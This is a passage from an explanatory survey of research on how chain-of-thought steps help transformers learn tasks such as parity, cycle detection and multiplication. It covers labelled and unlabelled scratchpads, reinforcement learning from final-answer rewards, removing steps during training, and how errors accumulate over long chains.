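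Adding layers makes the analysis harder. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends Kim and Suzuki's setting to log₂ k layers. With ordinary connections between layers, the untrained layers would output nearly the same value everywhere, which would create noise of order 1/n, much larger than the signal of order 1/n². To prevent this, Huang and colleagues use preset gates that let each layer update only its own level of the tree. They also restrict attention by level, round the weights, and choose a separate learning rate for each stage.

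These changes make the proofs possible, but they don't seem necessary for the effect. Wies and colleagues found the same gap with a BERT-sized transformer, as did Wen and colleagues with standard GPT-2-style models of one to four layers.

Uniformly random bits matter more. Suppose each bit is 0 with probability 90%, so that its average is 0.8 when 0 counts as +1 and 1 as −1. For a 4-parity, the covariance between a secret bit and the answer is then

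0.8³ − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.18

while for an irrelevant bit it is 0. A learner could find the secret bits one at a time from the answers alone. Even for k = 32, the covariance would be about 0.0004, which is small but far above a billionth. Real data are rarely uniform, so a task that resembles parity may be easier to learn in practice. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* notes, however, that the signal can also become exponentially small for other input distributions and other problems.

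As in Malach's theorem, whoever writes the chains must already know the solution, in this case the secret bits. The labels for x₁ + x₂ show the learner that these two bits belong together, which is hard to tell from the answers alone. For parities, the result of Wies and colleagues requires a number of labelled steps proportional to n, and they leave open whether a constant number could give a similar advantage.

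## Which intermediate steps help training, and which do not?

Intermediate steps help gradient descent learn parity because each step depends on only a few tokens. But parity is unusually simple, because its input bits are independent and the possible targets form a known list. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of difficulty that applies to any task and use it to compare three kinds of scratchpad.

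### How many tokens must a learner read together?

The *globality degree* of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must read together to gain any usable information about the answer. The learner also gets the token counts for free, since attention can average over the whole input. For an input X with answer Y, the degree is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

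I(X[S], counts of X; Y) ≥ 1/n^c

for some constant c. Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the tokens and counts reveal about the answer. A k-parity has degree k if k is at most n/2, because any k − 1 of the secret bits reveal nothing.

The main example is the *cycle task*. The input is a shuffled list of one-way links among 2n points, followed by a question about whether a path joins two of them. Either the links form one cycle of length 2n, with the two points n steps apart, or they form two cycles of length n, with one of the points in each. For n = 3, an input might be

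a→x, m→y, q→a, t→m, y→t, x→q; from a to t?

These links form two cycles, a→x→q→a and m→y→t→m, so the answer is no. Someone who has read only a→x and x→q can't know this, because the link from q leads back to a if there are two cycles and to t if there is a single cycle.

In general, n − 1 links can't complete a cycle of length n or connect points n steps apart, so any n − 1 links look the same in both cases and the degree is at least n. Counting how often each point appears doesn't help, because every point starts one link and ends one. Even n links rarely help. For n = 7, only two of the 3,432 ways to choose seven of the 14 links give a complete cycle.

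Random networks are much easier because a model can score well on them without searching. On networks with 24 points and 24 links, a transformer reached about 80% accuracy, but a simple rule gets about 82% by answering yes exactly when the first point has an outgoing link and the second has an incoming link. On networks made only of cycles, where this rule fails, the model always answered yes, even when the search took just two steps.

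### Failure without steps

Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on the cycle task, using 512 new examples per update. The number of updates needed to learn the task grew roughly exponentially with n. For n of 7 or more, the 10-million-parameter model did not learn it within 100,000 updates, or about 51 million examples.

A model of this size can solve the task for n = 7, because it learned to do so when the training data also included smaller cycles. It learned the sizes in order and began to do better than guessing on n = 7 within 30,000 updates. The smaller cycles lower the globality of the whole mixture, which explains how the model starts learning but not how it progresses from small cycles to large ones.

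Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as n grows. They prove one direction for one variant of the cycle task. In this variant, the points form n levels of three, with links from each level to the next and from the last back to the first. Each set of three links rearranges three objects. If the combined rearrangements leave every object in place, the links form three cycles of length n. Otherwise, the combined rearrangements rotate the objects, and the links form one cycle of length 3n. The links from any n − 1 levels give no information about which case holds.

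By the theorem, gradient descent cannot beat guessing on this task by any useful margin. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compose permutations of three objects, so the task is hard to learn rather than to express. The proof constructs many nearly uncorrelated targets that are indistinguishable under the untrained model, and the rest is essentially the same as the proof for k-parity.

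The proof assumes random starting weights and position vectors, attention in both directions, and slightly inexact gradients averaged over all possible inputs. The models in the experiments could attend only to earlier positions, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Abbe and colleagues note that restricting attention this way, or choosing position vectors well, could make some tasks of higher globality learnable.

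The other direction of the conjecture, that low globality makes a task learnable, poorly predicts what transformers learn in practice. Token counts determine the parity of all n bits, so Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformer can learn it. But *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that small transformers failed to fit even their training data. Counts also determine a sum modulo a fixed number, yet Tsilivis and colleagues report that four-layer transformers could not learn such sums from answers alone but learned them easily with chains of thought.

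The conjecture requires only that some suitable transformer succeed, so these failures don't refute it. But they fit a wider pattern that Altabaa and colleagues found when they tested seven other theories of what transformers can do in one pass. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy.

### Space without labels

Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad *agnostic* if the model can write anything before the answer and the training loss depends only on the answer. They prove that, even with an agnostic scratchpad of polynomially many tokens, gradient descent still fails on the three-level-wide variant of the cycle task. This holds even if the loss averages over every scratchpad the model might write. They conjecture the same for every task whose globality grows with n.

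With that many tokens, a transformer can express every problem in P. But an untrained model's tokens have almost no connection to the answer, so the gradient doesn't indicate which tokens would be better. The theorem assumes a fixed training distribution. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) instead uses a curriculum that changes the inputs during training to elicit useful thought tokens without labelling them.

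### Labelled steps

An *educated* scratchpad has a label for every step. Its globality is the largest number of tokens that any single step requires, where earlier steps count as input. Running parities have globality 2, since each depends on the previous parity and one new bit.

For the cycle task, the chain follows the links from the first point until it reaches the second point or returns to the start. In the example above, the chain is a→x→q→a, followed by 0 for "no". The chain's globality is 3, however long the cycles are, because a learner can get usable information about the next step from just the current point and the two ends of the first link in the list. That link starts at the current point in about one case in 2n, and its other end is then the next step. The information is small, but it counts as usable because it shrinks only polynomially with n.

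With these chains, the transformer learned the cycle task easily as n grew. With running parities, it also learned the parity of the first 200 of 400 bits.

More steps are not always better. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), transformers learned to find a value by following a path through a tree. Adding redundant steps helped most when the tree had many branches at each point and the extra depth was moderate.

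Low globality also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a general procedure. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on networks of 24 points where the chain always took six steps, then tested it on networks of the same size where it took 12. The model was perfect on the training distribution but failed the test. Since the inputs were equally long, the model must have learned something specific to chains of six steps.

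### Steps that depend only on the last one

The *inductive* scratchpad prevents this by making every step look the same. The model computes each state from the question and the previous state alone:

s[i] = g(question, s[i − 1])

On the example with points a and t, it works as follows:

| What the model can read | What it writes |
|---|---|
| The question | a |
| The question and a | x |
| The question and x | q |
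| The question and q | a, then the answer 0 |

Abbe and colleagues enforce this by blocking attention to every state before the previous one and numbering the positions as if the previous state came directly after the question. They also recompute the previous state's vectors, which would otherwise contain information from the state before it. The model's input then doesn't indicate how many steps have passed. A model trained on six-step chains also solved the 12-step networks.

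For addition, the state has to include everything the next step needs. One method keeps the digits to be added in the same place by rotating both numbers. Here is 46 + 98, with a slash before each number and random letters as padding:

| State | First number | Second number | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | fs/46 | ih/98 | /kckn | 0 |
| 1 | 6fs/4 | 8ih/9 | 4/kck | 1 |
| 2 | 46fs/ | 98ih/ | 44/kc | 1 |
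| End | | | 144/kc | |

At each step, the model adds the rightmost digit of each number and the carry, puts the new digit at the front of the answer, and moves the digits it just added to the front of their numbers. First, 6 + 8 gives 4 with a carry of 1, and then 4 + 9 + 1 gives 4 with a carry of 1. When the slashes reach the right end, only the carry remains.

A second method spreads the input digits over a fixed number of slots, with random gaps between them. It leaves the digits in place and records a pointer to each one. For parity, each state contains a pointer to a slot, the bit in that slot and the parity so far. If the bits 0, 1 and 1 are in slots 1, 2 and 4, the states are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 0).

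| Task | Input format | Longest in training | Longest solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Random gaps | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits |
| Addition | Random gaps | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Addition | Random letters before each number | 4 digits | 26 digits |

The results varied with the random seed, and the figures for addition are medians. Part of the success comes from the input format. The parity inputs had 60 slots, so training on 30 bits with random gaps covered every position that a 55-bit input uses. An earlier method that marked each bit with a hint generalized from 30 to 50 bits with an ordinary scratchpad. The cycle task gives clearer evidence for the inductive scratchpad because the two scratchpads were compared on the same networks.

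### Correct chains from different sources

The chains discussed so far all follow one procedure per task, but real training sets often combine several. MathInstruct, for example, merges 13 sets of worked solutions, some in words and others as computer programs. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, study learning from correct chains that reach the same answers by different procedures, or "thinkers". They assume that chains from any one thinker would be easy to learn from.

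Suppose the task is to recognise whether a digit belongs to a secret set, which contains 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9. Method A checks whether the digit is between 3 and 5, then whether it is 8 or 9, and answers 1 if either check succeeds. Method B checks whether the digit is outside the range 0 to 2, then whether it is neither 6 nor 7, and answers 1 if both checks succeed.

| Digit | Steps of method A | Steps of method B | Answer |
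|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Each method on its own shows how the set divides into ranges. But if the training data use method A whenever the answer is 0 and method B whenever it is 1, every chain is either 0, 0 or 1, 1, which gives no information beyond the answer.

Joshi and colleagues use the same idea with functions that decrypt messages. They prove that learning from just two thinkers can be as hard as breaking the encryption, even if every chain is labeled with the thinker who produced it. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers, or that a simple type of pseudorandom generator exists.

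The learner can still train a separate model on each thinker's chains. For a new question, one of the two resulting chains will very probably be right, but the learner may have no efficient way to find out which.

Mixing can also hurt when thinkers are chosen at random and the chains are unlabelled. If half the thinkers use method A and the other half do its two checks in reverse order, the steps for both 4 and 9 are equally likely to be 1, 0 or 0, 1, so the chains no longer distinguish the two ranges. Joshi and colleagues prove that such mixtures can be just as hard to learn from, although their proof needs the number of thinkers to grow with the size of the problem. A fairly small set of chains from one thinker would be enough, so filtering for a consistent method can matter even when every solution is correct.

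Learning is easier if the learner can choose which questions to get chains for. In each round, Joshi and colleagues' algorithm requests a small batch of chains from one thinker, trains a model on them, and gives more weight to the questions the model gets wrong. The next round's chains come from another thinker, who can use a different procedure. The final prediction is a weighted vote of the models. The number of chains needed from each thinker doesn't depend on the permitted error ε. A smaller ε requires only more answers without chains and a few more rounds.

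### Parity with the steps in any order

The hardness theorems concern worst cases. In k-parity, thinkers can add the secret bits in different orders, which gives k! procedures, or about 3 × 10^64 for k = 50. Mixing these procedures in the training data makes learning slower but not infeasible.

When the order is fixed, the change from one running parity to the next always reveals the same secret bit, and about log n examples are enough to identify all the secret bits. The change could come from any secret bit if the orders are mixed. For example, if three secret bits are 1, 0 and 1, one order gives the chain 1, 1, 0 and another gives 0, 1, 0. Both chains show that two of the bits are 1, but not which two.

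This count still tends to be higher when a given secret bit is 1, while irrelevant bits have no effect on it. A learner can therefore find the secret bits by measuring how strongly each input bit correlates with the count. Joshi and colleagues prove that about k log n examples are enough, even if each step has a constant probability of error below one half. If the orders are random and k is at most n/2, no method can succeed with fewer than about k log(n/k)/log k examples.

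They then trained four-layer transformers on error-free chains for 100-bit inputs, with k = 50, 75 and 90. When all the chains used the same order, the number of examples needed to exceed 95% accuracy hardly changed with k. When each example used a new random order, that number grew roughly in proportion to k, but the models still reached 100% accuracy.

When the order is random, the model cannot predict the next running parity with certainty, but it can learn the odds. If 30 of 50 secret bits are 1, the first running parity has a 60% chance of being 1. These odds depend on each secret bit separately, which may be why gradient descent can find the secret bits from the running parities but not from the final parity alone.

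### When the data show only fragments

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, propose that intermediate steps help because ordinary text covers closely related topics together and distantly related ones separately. An article about France names its capital, and an article about Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts mention France's capital and its climate together. A model can connect the two facts by writing "Paris" before answering.

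In terms of probabilities, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(B | A) · P(C | B)

Suppose A, B and C form a chain in which each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and neighbours agree 90% of the time. Then A and C agree 82% of the time. A model that was never trained on A and C together might estimate 50%. If it has learned that neighbours agree only 80% of the time, estimating the agreement between A and C through B gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, which is much closer to 82%. Prystawski and colleagues prove that intermediate steps reduce the error in this way for chains of variables when the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. Their proof assumes an ideal learner whose estimates are pulled towards equal probabilities.

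The researchers generated ten random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that link to it. Each training example listed the values of a few variables close together in the network, in random order. For each network, they chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and never showed both variables in a pair in the same example. They then asked a small GPT-2-style transformer to estimate one variable in a pair from the other, either directly or after writing out other variables.

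Prystawski and colleagues varied both the data and the steps:

- **Local data.** Steps made the estimates significantly more accurate. The model did about as well when it chose the intermediate variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.
- **Irrelevant steps.** Writing out the same number of unrelated variables did not help.
- **The wrong neighbourhoods.** When the examples grouped variables that were close in a different network, the model did not learn reliable relations to connect.
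- **Nearly complete data.** When each example showed almost all the variables, steps gave no substantial advantage.

Steps were also unnecessary for pairs that had appeared together in local data, because direct estimates were almost perfect.

The model in this experiment wrote useful steps without any labelled reasoning. This doesn't contradict the theorem about agnostic scratchpads, because the model had already learned each link of the chain from the local examples. Its steps included enough variables to capture the known variable's whole influence on the target in 70% of cases, compared with 34% with the wrong neighbourhoods.

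Local data also made training more efficient. The model trained on it gave very accurate estimates with steps after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on complete data, including the pairs withheld from the other models, needed more than three times as much training to answer equally well without steps.

In this setting, a step is therefore useful when the training data closely connect it to the steps before and after it. Prystawski and colleagues suggest building datasets from overlapping groups of strongly related concepts that together cover a subject. They tested this only on artificial networks and consider it most relevant to models that reason without worked examples in the prompt.

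## Can a model find the steps by itself, or drop them once learned?

Reinforcement learning on final answers seems to make it unnecessary to train on chains written by someone who already knows how to solve the problem. The model writes several chains for a question, a checker grades only the answers, and training makes the chains with correct answers more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero largely this way. But a chain can contain thousands of tokens, while the reward is a single number, so it isn't obvious how training can separate the good steps from the bad ones.

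### When a correct step pays off

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a model that already has a set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. They prove that training makes a choice more likely, on average, exactly when the following ratio is above 1:

P(correct answer | the model makes this choice) / P(correct answer | it makes another choice)

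Suppose a yes-or-no question needs T steps and the model gets each step right with probability p. The final answer is right if every step is right, and a coin flip otherwise. A chain with a correct first step is then 1 + p^(T−1) times as likely to end in the right answer as a chain with a wrong first step. With p = ½, this ratio is 1.5 for two steps but only about 1.001 for 11 steps. Detecting a difference that small takes several million chains.

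If correct steps keep a clear advantage over wrong ones throughout training, the number of updates needed grows only as the square of the chain's length. Otherwise, training can take exponentially long or settle on wrong steps that often happen to give the right answer. Barzilai and colleagues show that this can happen even on very simple problems if the starting model is poor.

### Learning to follow a path from the answer alone

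Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer. Their task, *chain identification*, gives the model two separate paths of n points each, as a shuffled list of one-way links, and a starting point. The model has to name the end of the path that contains the starting point. For n = 4, an input might be

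q→t, m→y, a→x, y→b, x→q, b→s; start at x

The paths are a→x→q→t and m→y→b→s, so the answer is t. The model writes one point after another until it reaches t or s. It gets a reward of 1 for t and 0 for s, regardless of the points in between.

Tracking rearrangements of five objects reduces to this task, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and log precision can solve it at every length in one pass. A one-layer transformer can solve it if it writes enough intermediate steps. At each step, attention finds the link that starts at the last point written, and the model writes the point at the other end.

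A model could also succeed by usually stepping backwards, sometimes stepping forwards, and almost never crossing to the other path. It would take many steps but nearly always stop at the right end. Since the reward ignores the length of the chain, both procedures can score arbitrarily close to 100%.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that policy gradient, which adjusts the weights to increase the average reward, learns to step forwards if a fixed share of the training questions start within a fixed distance of the end. Training time then grows as n², and the model also solves questions that start farther from the end than any in training. But if no training question starts within, say, the last tenth of a path, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time exponential in n.

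A simplified version of the argument shows why the easy questions matter. Suppose each step goes forwards with probability 60% and otherwise jumps to a random point. After a jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. Now raise the probability of a forward step to 70%:

| Links to the end | Average reward at 60% | Average reward at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| 30 | 50.00001% | 50.001% |

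The improvement is easy to detect on the short path but hardly changes the reward on the long one, where the model almost always jumps before reaching the end. The rule it reinforces, following the link from the current point, is the same everywhere, so a model that learns it near the end can use it on the whole path.

The proof simplifies the learning problem in several ways. The transformer has no softmax in its attention, training changes only the attention weights, and the gradients are exact averages. The model also starts out slightly biased toward forward steps over backward ones, which partly builds in the choice between the two procedures. The positive theorem excludes questions of intermediate difficulty, though Ran-Milo and colleagues think a better proof could drop this condition.

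Their experiments suggest that most of these assumptions are unnecessary. They trained all the weights of one-layer transformers from tiny random values, using sampled chains. With paths of 12 points and a uniform mix of starting points, the model answered 99.3% of test questions correctly and took the direct route to the end on 94.2%. When every training question started at most four links from the end, the model solved all the test questions, including those that needed 11 steps, and always took the direct route.

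### Easy questions for pretrained models

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained two language models with 3 billion parameters on systems of equations such as x₃ = x₄ + 1 modulo 2. The equations came in random order, and the model had to find the value of one variable. The reward depended on the final answer and the output format. The difficulty of a question is the number of variables on the longest path of dependencies to the target. All the test questions had difficulty 15:

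| Difficulty of training questions | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only 15 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Up to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Up to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the models trained only on the hardest questions learned almost nothing. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, because training on difficulties 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8%, while training on 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%. Training only on very easy questions also failed, unlike in the experiment with one-layer transformers.

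To see which procedure the model had learned, they used questions with a single path of dependencies and had GPT-5.1 classify 100 correct solutions. It classified 98 as tracing the path back from the target and then computing the values forwards.

Questions with only two possible answers are especially hard for this kind of training, because half of all guesses earn a reward. When a guess is rarely right, a correct answer is much better evidence that the steps before it were right, but a weak model seldom produces one. Ran-Milo and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they tested a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic word problems that required 20 operations. The model solved 43% of these problems after training only on problems of that length, and 85% after training on a mix of problems with 10 to 20 operations. A problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts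 was right.

### Amplifying rare worked solutions

The starting model can also provide the signal. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) assume that the pretraining data contain some complete worked solutions among many bare answers. Their main task is to compute the parity of all n bits. A fraction p of the training examples list every running parity, and the rest give only the answer.

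During pretraining, transformers quickly learned to write correct running parities but could not learn to answer directly. They also reproduced the data's mix of long and short responses. With p = 25%, about 25 of every 100 sampled responses were long and correct. The other 75 were one-token guesses, half of them right.

If the model always chooses its most probable next token (*greedy decoding*), the long responses disappear. The first running parity is simply the first bit, so all 25 long responses begin with it, and so do about 37.5 of the short ones. Of these 62.5 responses, more stop after the first token than continue. The model therefore writes the first bit, stops, and is right half the time. It produces long responses only when their share, p, is larger than (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

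Reinforcement learning changes the mix. In the simplest version, the model trains again on its own correct responses. Of the 100 responses above, these are the 25 long ones and 37.5 of the short ones, so the long share rises to 40%. In general, one round turns p into

2p / (1 + p)

which doubles the odds of a long response. Starting from 25%, one round is enough to exceed 1/3. Starting from 1% takes six rounds, and from one in a million, 19.

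In the experiment with 50 bits and p = 25%, greedy accuracy was still about 50% after more than 10 million pretraining examples. Reinforcement learning on a small number of further examples raised it to 100% and lengthened the typical response from one token to 50. Rewarding only the final answer generally worked, although one method became unstable when it sampled with high randomness. Starting reinforcement learning too early could make the responses longer without making them correct.

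Tsilivis and colleagues prove the effect for a series of linear predictors like Malach's. After pretraining and about log((1 − p)/p) rounds of reinforcement learning, the model computes parity perfectly. The total number of updates is polynomial in n, as long as p shrinks no faster than polynomially in n. The theorem's reward requires every token of a long response to be correct, which is stricter than the reward in some of the experiments.

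A shallow transformer can express parity without any written steps, so the task doesn't require longer responses. The responses grow because the model has learned to answer correctly when it writes more. This may explain part of why responses get longer during the training of models such as R1-Zero, which people often take as a sign that the problems need longer reasoning.

The same recipe worked for multiplying five-digit numbers, where greedy accuracy rose from about 0% to about 100%. It failed for seven-digit numbers when only 10% of the examples showed the working, because the model had not learned to use the long format during pretraining. In another experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with worked solutions in only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly brought it up to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on complete solutions. Its responses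 at first resembled the worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, but later became longer and quite different. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the model was then drawing on its original pretraining.

### Why unlabelled scratchpads can fail

These successes are consistent with the theorem of Abbe and colleagues that a scratchpad without labels does not help gradient descent on their cycle task. Training on the average reward also provides no labels for the steps, but the results can differ because the starting weights and the data are different.

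Abbe and colleagues assume random starting weights and a task where no small set of tokens reveals anything about the answer. In the parity experiment of Tsilivis and colleagues, the model has already seen labelled steps during pretraining, and reinforcement learning only has to make them more common. In chain identification, some questions start one link from the end, so a single link gives the answer. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that without such easy questions, training fails much as Abbe and colleagues found. Their one-layer experiments began with tiny random weights, so easy questions can be enough for this task even without pretraining.

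For harder tasks, learning depends heavily on how often the starting model succeeds. If it writes a correct chain once in a million attempts, it needs about a million attempts to get its first useful reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves lower bounds on the number of reward checks that linear next-token predictors need, and these bounds depend on the starting model's probability of a correct response.

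Even a good starting model doesn't guarantee success. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a case where good responses are reasonably likely at first, but some become rare during training while the average reward rises. Getting within ε of the best possible reward and staying there then takes a number of updates exponential in 1/√ε.

### Withdrawing the steps

Writing steps takes time, so a model that can write them correctly would answer faster if it could learn to do without them. *Implicit chain of thought* uses the steps in training but not when the model answers. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an early version, trained a network to predict the hidden states of a teacher model that writes its steps, given only the question.

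Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that works better. They first train a model to write all the steps, then remove tokens from the beginning of the chain, a few at a time, and continue training. For 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408, with the digits of each number reversed, the training data change as follows:

| Tokens removed | Steps the model writes | Answer |
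|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

Each removal changes the task suddenly, which can destabilise training. To keep training stable, Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser's running statistics at each removal and occasionally removed extra tokens ahead of schedule. Removing tokens from the end of the chain worked less well than removing them from the beginning.

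| Model and task | Trained on answers only | Steps withdrawn | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 5-digit multiplication | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38% | 51% | 68% |

On nine-digit multiplication, the model whose steps had been withdrawn was 11 times faster than the one that wrote them out. It had the same architecture as the model trained only on answers and did the same amount of computation per question. So even a model with 117 million parameters can multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps, but training on answers alone failed to produce the weights to do so. On GSM8K, withdrawing the steps removed much of their benefit. Its word problems vary more than multiplication does, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models lacked the capacity to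 solve them directly or only failed to learn how.

### One level of the tree in each layer

Huang and colleagues prove that withdrawing steps can work for k-parity. Their chain is the same tree of parities that Kim and Suzuki use. Instead of removing one token at a time, they remove a whole level of the tree at each stage, so training takes log₂ k stages instead of about k. For k = 8, the stages are:

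| Stage | Intermediate parities the model can read | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs and groups of four | Layer 1 combines secret bits into pairs |
| 2 | Groups of four | Layer 2 combines pairs into groups of four |
| 3 | None | Layer 3 combines the groups of four into the answer |

When a level is removed, zeros replace it. The layer trained in the previous stage computes the missing parities at those positions, and the next layer reads them. Each stage needs one update and slightly more than n² new examples. Later stages don't change the trained layers, because those layers' gradients become so small that rounding the weights to whole numbers cancels any change.

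After the last stage, a transformer with log₂ k layers computes the parity in a single pass, with an error that shrinks almost exponentially as n grows. It still needs k − 1 blank positions after the question so that it can compute all the parities on one level in parallel. In Deng and colleagues' method, by contrast, the text gets shorter as steps are removed.

The theorem doesn't show that a model would discover this arrangement by itself, because Huang and colleagues fix in advance which layer handles which level. They tested the method on 30-bit inputs with k = 16, using a four-layer model with the same fixed structure. The error jumped each time they removed a level of written steps, then quickly fell. After 2,000 updates, the model was 100% accurate without written steps, and each layer attended to the two inputs of each parity on its level.

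### When the layers run out

Dropping the written steps moves their computation into the model's layers, so the limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute still apply. The parity tree fits well because doubling k, the number of secret bits, adds only one level, so 32 layers would be enough for about 4 billion secret bits. But if each step depends on the one before and there is no shortcut, 32 layers can replace only about 32 steps.

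For swaps of five objects, a number of layers that grows logarithmically with the length of the sequence is also enough. But if TC0 and NC1 differ, no training method can make a fixed number of layers work at every length. Gradually removing the written steps during training can help a model find weights that solve a problem without them, but only if such weights exist.

In Deng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 Small could not learn to drop every step when multiplying 11-digit numbers. It was still more than 70% accurate when it wrote only some of the steps, which was four times as fast as writing them all. The researchers attribute the failure to the model's limited capacity. The TC0 limit doesn't explain it, because constant-depth circuits with majority gates can multiply numbers of any length. The model may have been too small for numbers this long, or training may have missed a solution.

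Removing whole levels at once would be harder for ordinary language models, because a worked solution to a word problem usually has no explicit tree, like parity's, that determines which steps can be removed together. Huang and colleagues note that dividing such a solution into stages would require another rule.

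## Do learned steps work on longer problems?

Expressivity theorems don't show whether a model trained on problems up to some length can solve longer ones. They prove that some weights work at every length, but other weights fit the same training data and fail on longer problems. Suppose the data contain running parities for strings of up to 30 bits. A model that has learned the rule has zero training error, but so does one that writes 30 correct parities and then always writes 0.

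A model that has learned the right rule can still fail on a long chain, because each step is another chance to make a mistake.

### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one error makes the final answer wrong. A chain of t steps then succeeds with probability p^t. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the success rate is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

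Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around. The longest chain that succeeds with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps:

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it makes chains of ten times the length feasible.

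In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used a similar calculation to argue that transformers may be inherently limited on tasks with many dependent steps. Their experiments seemed to support this. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. GPT-3, fine-tuned on complete scratchpads, was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed entirely on larger ones.

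Their theorem does allow for recovery. Let ε be the probability of a new error at each step, and c the probability that a step turns a wrong value back into the right one. If sₙ is the probability that the value after n steps is right, then

sₙ = (1 − ε) · sₙ₋₁ + c · (1 − sₙ₋₁)

which settles at c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a model that continues from a wrong value reaches the right one only by luck. But a model can also reread its work and repair it. With ε = 0.1% and c = 1%, success levels off at about 91%, however long the chain becomes.

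Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing any reasoning. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The larger that share, the less accurate models were at turn 100, even models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern, or because the text no longer contained their reasoning from earlier turns.

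Newer models do better than those measured in 2023. Baherwani and colleagues report that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, although five-digit ones still require written steps. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5, a 2025 model, managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. But addition can be done in parallel, so this test doesn't show how well the models handle inherently serial tasks.

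Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further by correcting errors at every step. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It asks a language model for the next move again and again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right 99% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the vote succeeds with probability

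0.99^k / (0.99^k + 0.01^k)

The system has about a 34% chance of getting every move right with k = 3 and a 99% chance with k = 4. The votes must be independent, and someone has to divide the task into steps in advance. Each vote is also a separate call with only the information needed for that move, so the system doesn't write one long chain. Still, it shows that errors need not accumulate when each step is small and the system can correct it before going on.

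### Lines that are almost copies

A good format keeps each step small and makes it look the same at every length. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer transformer multiplied single digits correctly but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. The last step of its chains added as many as nine products at once. For 983 × 43, it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a layout in which every step of long multiplication involves only adjacent cells. Using this layout, a model with 321 parameters multiplied numbers 683 times longer than those in its training data.

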